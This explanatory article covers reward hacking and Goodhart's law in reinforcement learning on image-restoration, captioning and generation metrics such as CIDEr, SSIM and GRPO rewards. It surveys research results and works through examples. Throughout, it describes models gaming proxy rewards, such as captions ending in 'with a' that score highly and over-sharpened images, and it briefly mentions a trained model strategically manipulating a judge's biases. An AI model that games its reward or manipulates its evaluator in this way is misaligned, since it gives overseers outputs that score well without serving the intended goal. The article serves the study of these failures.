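# What goes wrong when reinforcement learning optimises image-quality, caption and classifier scores

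## How does a score for images or captions become a training reward?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, each output gets a numerical score, and training shifts the model toward outputs that score higher. Researchers have used it since the mid-2010s to train captioners, which describe images in words, and since at least 2017 to train restoration systems, which remove noise, blur or compression damage or enlarge small pictures. Training uses too many outputs for people to grade by hand, so the score is usually computed automatically, for example by measuring how close an output is to a known correct image or how much it overlaps with captions that people wrote. Training on these scores has improved many systems, but it has also pushed some of them toward high-scoring outputs that nobody would want.

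*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph that a captioner described as "a tall building with a clock tower with a". This unfinished caption scored 160.1 on CIDEr, which measures how closely the word sequences in a caption match those in several human captions of the same picture. CIDEr scores can exceed 100. Captioners of this type, which were rewarded for this overlap during training, averaged between 102 and 106 in the same experiments.

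The intended goal in training a captioner is true and readable captions. CIDEr is a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for that goal. The reward is the number that reinforcement learning is used to raise, and for images and captions it is in practice always a proxy. The policy is the model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible output.

Goodhart's law is that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal when it is optimised. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a pattern observed in data usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, define a Goodhart effect as optimisation destroying the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value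 alignment*, distinguish a weak form, where optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, from a strong form, where it harms the goal.

Reward hacking means raising the reward in a way that does not serve the intended goal, or that damages it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. It shows that when every stochastic policy is allowed, a pair of reward functions meets this definition only if one of them is constant. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a more usable test, in which a score counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the outputs of some base policy, typically the model before reinforcement learning. Hacking has occurred if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. The correlation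 requirement excludes cases such as a "proxy" that is the true reward with its sign reversed.

Whether the clock-tower captioner is reward hacking depends on the definition. If it names objects more accurately than before reinforcement learning, people might still prefer its captions overall, and it would then not count as reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Under the looser definition, the dangling words are a hack even if people prefer the captions.

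In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write that a higher proxy score goes with better outputs early in training, but that strong optimisation later drives the policy toward unusual outputs on which the proxy is unreliable. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher reward stops bringing better results.

### From a score to an update

The usual way to train on a score is the policy gradient. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, gave the version that captioning research took up, building on an algorithm from 1992 called REINFORCE. The captioner draws a caption at random, word by word, according to its current probabilities. A program scores the finished caption. The training procedure subtracts a baseline, roughly the score one would expect for that image, and then adjusts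 the model so that the caption becomes likelier if the difference is positive and less likely if it is negative. In symbols:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p_\theta}\big[(r(w) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(w)\big]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, $p_\theta(w)$ is the probability of output $w$, $r(w)$ is its reward and $b$ is the baseline. The last factor is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $w$ more likely. The formula contains no derivative of $r$, so any program can compute the score. The update uses only the value it returns, with no information about why an output scored well.

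Subtracting a baseline $b$ from the reward leaves the gradient unchanged on average, as long as $b$ does not depend on the sampled caption. The probabilities of all possible captions add up to 1, so the baseline's contribution cancels out: $b\sum_w \nabla_\theta p_\theta(w) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$. A good baseline reduces noise. Without one, training would raise the probability of every sampled caption with a positive score, and the better captions would come out ahead only after a great deal of sampling. Rennie and colleagues used as their baseline the score of the caption that the current model would give at test time, when it takes the most likely word at each step, so a sampled caption gains probability only if it scores higher than that one.

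### The group baseline

Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 uses Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning in language models. The older standard, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. GRPO drops that network. It draws a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, scores them all, and computes for each one an advantage:

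$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

In GRPO, an output's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other outputs for the same prompt, so GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). DeepSeekMath drew 64 answers to each question. Image work uses fewer samples. For example, *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (Liang, 2025) drew five captions per picture.

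Suppose a captioner draws four captions with CIDEr scores of 90, 100, 110 and 140. The mean is 110 and the standard deviation about 18.7, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. If the caption with 140 ends in "with a", every word in it receives +1.60, including the stray ending. If the scores had been 110.0, 110.1, 110.2 and 110.5, the advantages would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation turns differences too small for any reader to notice into full-sized updates to the policy, even if the proxy is wrong about those differences.

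GRPO clips the update, which leaves little incentive to move an output's probability very far in one step. It also adds a KL penalty, which grows as the policy drifts from a reference model, usually the starting model. Self-critical training has no such penalty. In Liang's experiment, ordinary training gave a CIDEr score of 84.3. Starting from that model, self-critical training raised the score to 97.6 and GRPO raised it to 100.0.

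Some odd habits that appear during training come from the algorithm, not the score. *OR Else* (2026) reports that the GRPO objective itself has a bias that can favour longer responses, and that a later variant called Dr. GRPO corrects it. A captioner that grows wordy under GRPO may therefore be hacking its reward, or may be affected by this bias.

### The scores in use

The scores fall into six families, and several are known by abbreviations. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, expresses the average squared difference between the pixels of two images on a logarithmic scale, in decibels. SSIM compares the images' local brightness, contrast and pattern, while LPIPS compares their features inside a neural network. CLIP-IQA, MUSIQ and MANIQA are neural networks that rate a single image without comparing it with another. BLEU, METEOR and CIDEr compare a text with human-written ones.

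| Family | Examples | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-reference metric | PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS | Closeness to a known correct image | Much of what makes one error worse than another to a viewer |
| No-reference metric | CLIP-IQA, MUSIQ, MANIQA | How good the output looks by itself | Whether the output shows what was really there |
| Caption matching | CIDEr, BLEU, METEOR | Overlap with reference captions | The image itself |
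| Classifier or recogniser confidence | Probability of the label "dog"; similarity to a stored face | Features tied to one label or identity | Everything else in the picture |
| Reward model | A network fitted to people's choices between outputs | Likely human preference | Flaws that were rare in the outputs people compared |
| Judge model | A vision-language model with a grading prompt | Whatever the prompt lists | Whatever the judge model fails to perceive |

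The gap is plainest in the third row, because most caption-matching scores don't use the image. *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards* (2017) lists incorrect captions sampled during training that still had high CIDEr scores. It lowers the reward when a second model classifies the generated caption as not implied by the human one. References can also be incomplete, so *CCCaption* (2026) scores how many of the image's facts a caption covers and how many of the caption's facts the image supports. Another option is to measure the similarity between caption and image directly with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text. This reward can leave captions ungrammatical, and *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) got more grammatical captions after adding a separate grammar reward. *VCap* (2026) uses a judge model that takes the image as input and scores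 the caption in whole numbers from 0 to 10 for correctness, completeness and text quality.

Recent restoration systems tend to mix metrics from different families. *PrismRestore* (2026) puts PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS in a "fidelity" group and the three no-reference metrics in a "perceptual quality" group, and rewards both. *PaAgent* (2026), a portrait-restoration system, combines a multimodal model's assessment with objective quality scores into a reward of 1 or 0. A mixture covers more of the goal than any of its parts, but someone has to choose the weights or thresholds, and the resulting reward is still a proxy for that goal.

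### Why train on a score at all?

Given the clock tower, why not leave the scores for evaluation and train in the ordinary way?

Researchers use reinforcement learning partly because many scores offer no usable gradient. Ordinary training depends on calculating how a tiny change in the output would change the loss. CIDEr counts matching word sequences, and a caption can't move from "dog" to "cat" in tiny steps. A judge model's rating, such as a 7, doesn't provide a gradient either. PSNR and SSIM do, and a network can follow their gradients directly through the pixels.

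The ordinary losses also fit the task badly. A captioner normally learns to predict the next word given the correct previous words. At test time it has only its own previous words, so mistakes accumulate, and its captions are then evaluated on a different measure from the one used in training. Rennie and colleagues' basic model scored 90.9 on CIDEr after ordinary training and 106.3 after reinforcement learning on CIDEr, which also raised its BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR scores. The choice of score mattered, since training on METEOR raised METEOR from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr to 80.5. In image restoration, the complaint is that pixel-by-pixel fitting gives over-smooth pictures. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) make this point in *IRPO* when arguing for a further round of training on rewards.

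Benchmarks also rank systems by these scores, which gives teams that want to rank first a strong reason to train on them. *CIDEr* (2014), for example, came with an implementation on the public evaluation server for MS COCO, the standard captioning dataset. The rankings can be badly wrong. *Show and Tell* (2016) reports that in the 2015 COCO challenge, the top machine entry had a CIDEr of 0.943 (94.3 on the scale used above), while human captions had 0.854 and came eighth. Human judges ranked the human captions first by a wide margin.

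### From face enhancement to GRPO

Rennie and colleagues raised the best CIDEr score on the COCO server from 104.9 to 114.7, and training captioners on the test metric became a normal second stage of training. The first image restoration systems instead used reinforcement learning to make choices, while networks trained in the ordinary way produced the pixels.

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Attention-Aware Face Hallucination via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, enlarged small, blurry faces one region at a time. A policy picks a patch, a second network sharpens it, and after 25 rounds the policy receives a single reward: minus the mean squared error against the true high-resolution face. That amounts to a PSNR reward, since

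$$\mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\mathrm{MAX}^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

where MAX is the largest possible pixel value, so lower error always means higher PSNR. REINFORCE trained the policy; the sharpening network learned by direct gradients on squared error. The system beat the next best method by 1.66 to 2.59 decibels of PSNR across four tests, and led on SSIM too. An extended version by Shi, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Face Hallucination by Attentive Sequence Optimization with Reinforcement Learning*, added to the reward a term for how much of the face the policy had attended to.

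In *Crafting a Toolchain for Image Restoration by Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2018) gave an agent 12 small networks to use as tools, each built for a certain level of blur, noise or JPEG damage. At every step the agent applies one tool or stops, and its reward is the change in PSNR, so the rewards add up to the total PSNR gain. The agent learned by deep Q-learning rather than a policy gradient, estimating the future reward of each action and taking the action with the highest estimate. It matched a single large network with 82.2% less computation. Yu and colleagues noted that other quality metrics could replace PSNR. PrismRestore, which also learns to choose restoration tools, now uses other metrics as rewards and trains with GRPO.

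GRPO needs a group of different outputs for the same input, but a restoration network normally gives only one. Xu and colleagues added small modules that draw four internal settings at random, so that the same damaged photograph yields several candidates. Their reward combines PSNR, SSIM, LPIPS, CLIP similarity, an aesthetic score, a judge model's score and task-specific checks. Many image generators also need added randomness, because they turn a given sample of starting noise into an image by a fixed path. Flow-GRPO adds randomness along that path. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count over 200 papers on such uses of GRPO since mid-2025, including restoration, and warn that reward models for images are more open to reward hacking.

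### Other ways to push a score

Reinforcement learning is one of several ways to optimise a score. A network can follow the gradient of SSIM or LPIPS directly, as Cao and colleagues' sharpening network did with squared error. Euphonium, which Liu and colleagues describe, feeds the gradient of a reward model into each step of image generation. One can also leave the model unchanged, generate a hundred outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Manheim and Garrabrant do not specify an optimiser in their definition, and on their account the size of the problem depends on how much optimising power is applied to the proxy.

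Experiments that run gradient descent directly on a score can also show how that score might fail as a training reward. If gradient descent produces a bad image with an excellent score, a policy trained on that score would be rewarded for producing such images too. The policy may never produce them, though, because a policy gradient can reinforce only what the policy samples. An agent limited to 12 tools and a stop action also has far fewer ways to go wrong than a network that sets every pixel.

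## Why does a score that agrees with people stop agreeing once it is optimised?

To test a score, researchers typically collect a sample of outputs, ask people to rate them, and compute how well the ratings correlate with the scores. The correlation describes that sample, but training then shifts the model toward high-scoring outputs. After enough training, the model may usually produce outputs that were rare in the sample or missing from it. The correlation that Laidlaw and colleagues require of a proxy is similarly defined on a base policy's outputs, so it doesn't guarantee a correlation on the trained policy's outputs.

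Agreement also weakens among outputs that were in the original sample. Much of the correlation between a score and human ratings comes from easy comparisons, such as a clean photograph against a ruined one. Once a model makes only decent pictures, the remaining comparisons are between decent pictures and slightly better ones, and the score's errors may be as large as those differences in quality.

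### Four ways the link breaks

Manheim and Garrabrant sort Goodhart effects into four forms by their cause.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is quality plus random error, picking the highest score partly selects for error that raised it. CIDEr, for example, depends on which few people wrote the reference captions. If they all wrote "a man riding a wave", a caption in those words outscores an equally good one about a surfer. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this form unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical work on agents that are part of the world they act in, treats it as the easiest form to handle, because anyone who knows the typical size of the error can discount high scores accordingly.

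In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes outputs into a region where the score and quality are related differently. Suppose sharper photographs look better across the ordinary range, and someone fits a no-reference metric to them. A restoration system trained on this metric can keep sharpening until every edge has a halo, while its score keeps rising. The metric's rule was adequate for the data it was fitted to, but it doesn't hold this far outside that data. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a second version, in which the relationship itself changes at some boundary, as when an instrument reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. *Embedded Agency* compares the step from regressional to extremal Goodhart with the step from interpolation to extrapolation, so a discount worked out on ordinary outputs is little help with extreme ones.

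Causal Goodhart can occur without extreme outputs. In human captions, detail and accuracy may be correlated because looking carefully at a photograph tends to improve both. Rewarding a captioner for the number of details doesn't train it to examine the image more carefully, so it can produce captions of normal length that say the man has a red hat, whether or not there is a hat in the picture.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. On a captioning leaderboard, the organisers want good captioners, while the entrants want first place and train on CIDEr to get it. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after the story of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. A trained model might also be the adversary, and Wang and colleagues count strategic manipulation of a judge's biases as a form of reward hacking. An ordinary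 captioner can produce bad captions without any such strategy, because the first three forms of Goodhart are enough to cause them.

### The same correlation, two outcomes

The noise case is simple enough to work through. Let the score $S$ be the sum of quality $Q$ and error $E$, independent of each other, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. What is the expected quality of an output that scores 4? Quality and error have the same distribution, so on average each contributes half of the 4, and the answer is 2. More generally, with both means at zero,

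$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

So the score overstates the quality by a factor of two, but selection still helps considerably. About one output in 430 scores 4 or more. If we could rank the same outputs by quality itself, the output at that rank would have a quality of 2.83. Selecting by the noisy score gives 71% of that quality on average, and a higher score always means a higher expected quality.

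The right-hand column below replaces the normal error with a heavy-tailed one, drawn from a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and scaled so that its variance is again 1. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

| Score | Expected quality, normal error | Expected quality, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
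| 2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.2 |

The overall correlation between score and quality is 0.71 in both columns, so that number alone cannot distinguish the two scores. They behave much alike up to a score of 3. Above that, the heavy-tailed score stops being useful, and the quality of its highest-scoring outputs falls back toward average. An output that scores 10 is almost certainly an ordinary output with a huge error, because an error near 10 is rare but a quality of 10 is practically impossible. With the heavy-tailed error, roughly one output in 40,000 scores 20 or more, and a long training run can sample more than 40,000 outputs.

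Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved the general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If error and quality are independent, and the error's tail is heavy and sufficiently heavier than quality's, then the expected quality of outputs scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all outputs as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without bound. They also showed that a penalty for moving away from the starting model does not by itself prevent the first outcome.

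El-Mhamdi and Hoang reached similar results and turned them into a rule of thumb. If the correlation is $\rho$ and the error follows a power law, selection can become counterproductive when one keeps less than a fraction of about $\sqrt{\rho^{-2}-1}$ of the candidates. A correlation of 0.9 allows keeping the top 49%, and 0.99 the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% safely, as when picking the best of a hundred captions, requires a correlation of 0.99995. The tail of the error matters far more here than the second decimal of the correlation. For normal errors the limit is $\exp(-1/(2\varepsilon^2))$, where $\varepsilon^2=\rho^{-2}-1$, so a correlation of 0.99 allows keeping as few as about one candidate in 50 billion.

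Many real scores are bounded. SSIM and a classifier's probability cannot exceed 1, and many judge models grade on a fixed scale. Strictly, a bounded score has no heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues treat a bounded distribution as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed curve fits it well over its range. Whether this applies to a score between 0 and 1 depends on how large its worst errors are compared with the differences in quality that people care about.

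The assumption that the error is independent of quality is more troubling. An image metric may well make its largest errors on the strangest and worst images, because nobody used such images to build it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the error has the same zero average and the same variance at every level of quality, but a thicker tail when quality is lower. Maximising the score then drives expected quality to minus infinity rather than back to the average.

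Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, looked more closely at dependence between quality and error. When the two are jointly normal and quality varies more than the error, the correlation among top scorers still shrinks to zero, but expected quality keeps growing. They call this benign Goodhart. In their other example, large errors go with low quality, and expected quality falls to its minimum. It falls faster when the tail of the error is lighter, the reverse of what the independent case would suggest. Light tails are therefore reassuring only if we also know something about where the errors occur.

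### How rarely a proxy is safe

Could one design a proxy that never goes wrong in this way? Skalse and colleagues studied the question without assuming anything about how errors are distributed. Write $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for the average reward of a policy $\pi$ under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, for a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

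$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

If no such two policies exist, the pair is unhackable.

A proxy can rank every output correctly and still rank policies wrongly. Suppose a photograph has three possible captions: an excellent one worth 10, an acceptable one worth 6 and a wrong one worth 0. A proxy scores them 10, 5 and 0, which is the right order. A captioner that always gives the acceptable caption has a true reward of 6 and a proxy reward of 5. One that gives the excellent caption 55% of the time and the wrong one 45% of the time averages 5.5 on both. Switching from the first captioner to the second raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward, because the proxy undervalues the acceptable caption by one point.

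Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this to any set of allowed policies that includes some policy along with all slight variations of it. On such a set, two rewards are unhackable only if one gives every policy the same value or both rank all policies in the same order. The proof covers tasks with finitely many situations and actions, and it relies on average reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each situation. The theorem still holds when only nearly optimal or only nearly deterministic policies are allowed, because slight variations remain possible.

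The result reverses when the set of policies is finite. As long as the policies do not all behave identically, any true reward has an unhackable proxy that ranks them differently, by treating some unequal policies as ties. Yu and colleagues' restoration agent always takes the tool with the highest estimate, so it is closer to this case than a captioner that samples its words. But the theorem only shows that a safe proxy exists, and gives no reason to think that PSNR is one.

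The definition is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. Two rewards count as hackable if they disagree, however slightly, about a single pair of policies, even if training would never move from one policy to the other. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their theorem rules out a general safety certificate but leaves open how often hacking happens in practice.

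### Where the turning point comes from

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometric explanation of why quality first rises with the proxy and then falls. A policy that chooses among three captions can be drawn as a point in a triangle. At each corner the policy always gives one caption, and along each edge it never gives one of the three. Average reward changes linearly across the triangle, so each reward function corresponds to the direction in which average reward rises fastest. In longer tasks the triangle becomes a flat-sided solid in many dimensions, and a policy's position represents how often it takes each action in each situation.

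Take a photograph of a dog and these invented rewards:

| Caption | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| "a dog on a beach with a" | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| "a cat on a beach" | 0 | 0 |

A policy that starts with equal probabilities has an average true reward of 0.53. Following the steepest increase in the proxy makes the cat caption less likely and both dog captions more likely, with the broken one gaining probability twice as fast as the complete one. When the probability of the cat caption reaches zero, the complete caption is at 44%, the broken one is at 56%, and the true reward is 0.78. The policy is now at an edge of the triangle, where it can raise the proxy only by shifting probability from the complete caption to the broken one. By the end of training, it produces the broken caption every time, and the true reward has fallen to 0.60. The proxy rises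 throughout, from 0.60 at the start to 0.91 at the edge and 1.00 at the end.

If the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction are less than 90 degrees apart, optimising the proxy from a point inside the solid generally improves both at first. Each time the path meets a wall it has to turn, and the true reward may then start to fall. A fall is less likely when the angle between the two rewards is smaller.

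The picture gives a rule for stopping early. Suppose one knows that the angle between proxy and true reward is at most $\theta$. Let $\eta_i$ be the position of policy $\pi_i$, let $J_1$ be its average proxy reward, and let $m$ be the slope of the proxy when no wall is in the way. Training should stop as soon as

$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1})-J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert\eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < m\sin\theta$$

The left side is the proxy gained per unit of distance. In the dog example, the angle is 34 degrees and $m$ is 0.75, so the threshold is 0.42. Along the edge, the proxy rises by 0.14 per unit, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the edge, exactly at the peak.

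The rule does not usually do so well, because it stops when any possible true reward within the angle $\theta$ could begin to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, it prevented every drop in the true reward but gave up between 10% and 44% of that reward on average, depending on the kind and size of environment. The loss was smaller when the angle was small.

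Knowing $\theta$ is a harder problem. The angle depends on all possible outputs, including ones that the starting model almost never makes. If the starting captioner hardly ever broke off after "with a", the proxy and the true reward would agree almost perfectly on its captions, but the angle would still be 34 degrees. The correlation that researchers normally measure therefore does not give the bound the rule needs. If the value used for $\theta$ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and in the worst case the drop is as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from an expensive but trustworthy evaluation, such as expert judgement. They also note that the positions $\eta_i$ may be hard to estimate in large problems, and image restoration is a large problem.

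### Measured curves

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation come from language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted to plot true quality against the amount of optimisation. This would have taken a very large number of human ratings, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by which answer the gold model scored higher, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised GPT-3-style language models against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimisation never used.

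They optimised in two ways: with reinforcement learning, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. They measured the distance from the starting model as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence between the new policy and the old one. The gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

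The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures the initial gain from optimisation and $\beta$ measures how quickly errors reduce it. The peak, where the slope is zero, is at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ for best-of-n and at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for $n$ up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

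Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so the gold score peaked higher. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. Making the policy larger had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters began with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

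Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, the form of Goodhart's law in which the policy drifts to answers unlike those on which the proxy was trained. In their example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to favour length, including lengths at which it no longer helps. Independent, normally distributed error cannot explain the downturn, because under such error the gold score would have to rise whenever the proxy score did.

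Their gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people, so the curves do not measure any gap between the two. They also do not show how far to optimise for a given amount of preference data used to train the proxy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) addresses this question by adding the number of comparisons to the law.

An imperfect proxy does not always produce a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same amount. It still ranks outputs perfectly, so taking the best of more and more samples can never hurt. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025), who analysed selection methods and found conditions for steady improvement, hacking, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement.

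Experiments on image generators from 2025 and 2026 show parts of Gao and colleagues' curve, though most use other automatic scores in place of a gold model. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) trained diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture step by step, to raise a score for how attractive a picture is. Two earlier methods, ReFL and DRaFT, reached high scores, but their pictures became much less varied and matched their prompts much less closely. The paper measured the match with ImageReward and HPS, two models of human preference. ReFL and DRaFT follow the reward's own gradient rather than a policy gradient.

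*Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) looked for over-optimisation in much the same way, using ImageReward and CLIPScore, a measure of how well an image matches its text. Its visual comparison used images from DRaFT and from DDPO, a reinforcement learning method, taken from the last checkpoint before each had significantly collapsed. Later checkpoints would have made a poor comparison, which suggests that both methods can get much worse if training continues past their best point.

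*ReDiF* (2025) trained a fast image generator to imitate a slower one. The reward was based on how similar their images looked to pretrained image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of features. Once the fast model matched the slow one on those features, the reward stayed at its maximum or kept rising slowly, while the images stopped improving and then developed regular artefacts. By then, the changes that improved both the reward and the images had run out. The remaining changes barely altered the features, so the reward did not penalise them. Because the training reward could not show when to stop, *ReDiF* used a held-out metric to set the length of training.

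The size of the proxy also matters in image and video generation. *RewardDance* (2025) scaled reward models from 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and found less reward hacking and better output with the larger ones.

### How far can a good proxy go?

None of this makes failure certain. If a score is within $\delta$ of true quality for every possible output, then the highest-scoring output is at most $2\delta$ worse than the best one. The highest-scoring output's quality is at least its score minus $\delta$, and its score is at least that of the best output, which is at least the best output's quality minus $\delta$. If $\delta$ is small, one can therefore optimise as hard as one likes. However, testing a sample cannot establish that the bound holds for every possible output, and a single badly misjudged image is enough to violate the bound.

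As the normal example showed, even large errors are tolerable when they are light-tailed and roughly independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues checked two language reward models for signs of heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model, and also scored 16,000 strings written by a chat model with the larger one. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did the larger model's scores on the chat model's text. The larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for strings with extreme rewards but found only modest rewards. These results fit the considerable success of reward models in practice, although Kwa and colleagues warn that the errors are probably not independent of quality and that future rewards may have heavier tails.

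Karwowski and colleagues measured how often the turning point occurs, using 30,400 data points from small artificial environments such as grids, trees and random networks of states. They made each proxy by blending the true reward with a second, randomly drawn reward. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3% of the experiments. Random blends are not much like SSIM or CIDEr, so this figure is not an estimate of the chance that an image system will fail. The results do show that a flawed proxy can often be optimised to the end without a drop in the true reward, even when nobody has tried to limit its flaws.

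For images, the most direct support for optimising a proxy comes from people judging the results. *Z-Reward* (2026) trained an image generator on a reward model covering realism, attractiveness, physical plausibility and the match with the prompt. All four scores climbed steadily, and human raters preferred the optimised model in a blind comparison on held-out prompts. Such a comparison tests the images that optimisation produced rather than a sample of ordinary ones, but it can only be done after training. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) tries to use repeated human ratings to predict beforehand how much a small amount of optimisation against a given proxy will improve outputs in people's eyes.

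## What does SSIM measure, and which wrong images does it favour?

SSIM, short for structural similarity, is a full-reference metric from 2004 that researchers still use to compare and train restoration systems. Its designers wanted to replace mean squared error, which averages the squared error at each pixel and ignores the pattern the errors form. If every pixel of a photograph becomes 14.5 grey levels brighter, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the mean squared error is 210. Blur or heavy JPEG compression can give the same error, even though they remove detail and brightening preserves nearly all of it.

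SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images separately, and equals 1 when the images are identical. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) designed it this way because they reasoned that lighting changes the brightness and contrast of a scene but not the shapes of its objects, and that human vision has adapted to pick out those shapes. In *Image Quality Assessment*, they made five damaged copies of a photograph of a boat, all with a mean squared error of 210. SSIM was 0.99 for the copy with shifted brightness, 0.92 for stretched contrast, 0.77 for scattered black and white pixels, 0.71 for blur and 0.69 for JPEG compression.

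### The formula

To compute SSIM, a program places a small window at the same position on both images. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two patches inside it. Each has a mean brightness $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and their covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ is positive if they tend to get lighter and darker in the same places. The luminance, contrast and structure terms are

$$l=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\qquad c=\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\qquad s=\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_2/2}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2/2}$$

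and their product simplifies to

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1)(2\sigma_{xy}+C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

For 8-bit images, $C_1=(0.01\times255)^2\approx6.5$ and $C_2=(0.03\times255)^2\approx58.5$. These constants prevent division by nearly zero in black or flat areas. The window is 11 pixels on each side and gives most weight to its centre. The final score is the average over all the window's positions in the image. A patch whose light and dark areas are swapped can score below zero.

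Wang and colleagues tested SSIM on 344 compressed images, made from 29 photographs, that people had rated for quality. SSIM predicted the ratings better than PSNR and two other metrics on every measure of accuracy in the study. But all the damage came from two compression methods, so the test provides little evidence about how SSIM handles the odder errors that a neural network can make.

SSIM is also closer to squared error than its reputation suggests. When two patches have the same mean, the formula can be rearranged as

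$$1-\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{\mathrm{MSE}}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}$$

where MSE is the mean squared error inside the window. In other words, SSIM measures squared error relative to contrast. An error of a given size costs less in a busy patch than in a smooth one, which is reasonable, since texture tends to hide errors from viewers. *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical analysis of the metric, cites a comparison by Dosselmann and Yang of SSIM without its constants and squared error computed in the same windows. Squared error accounted for between 93% and 100% of the variation in SSIM.

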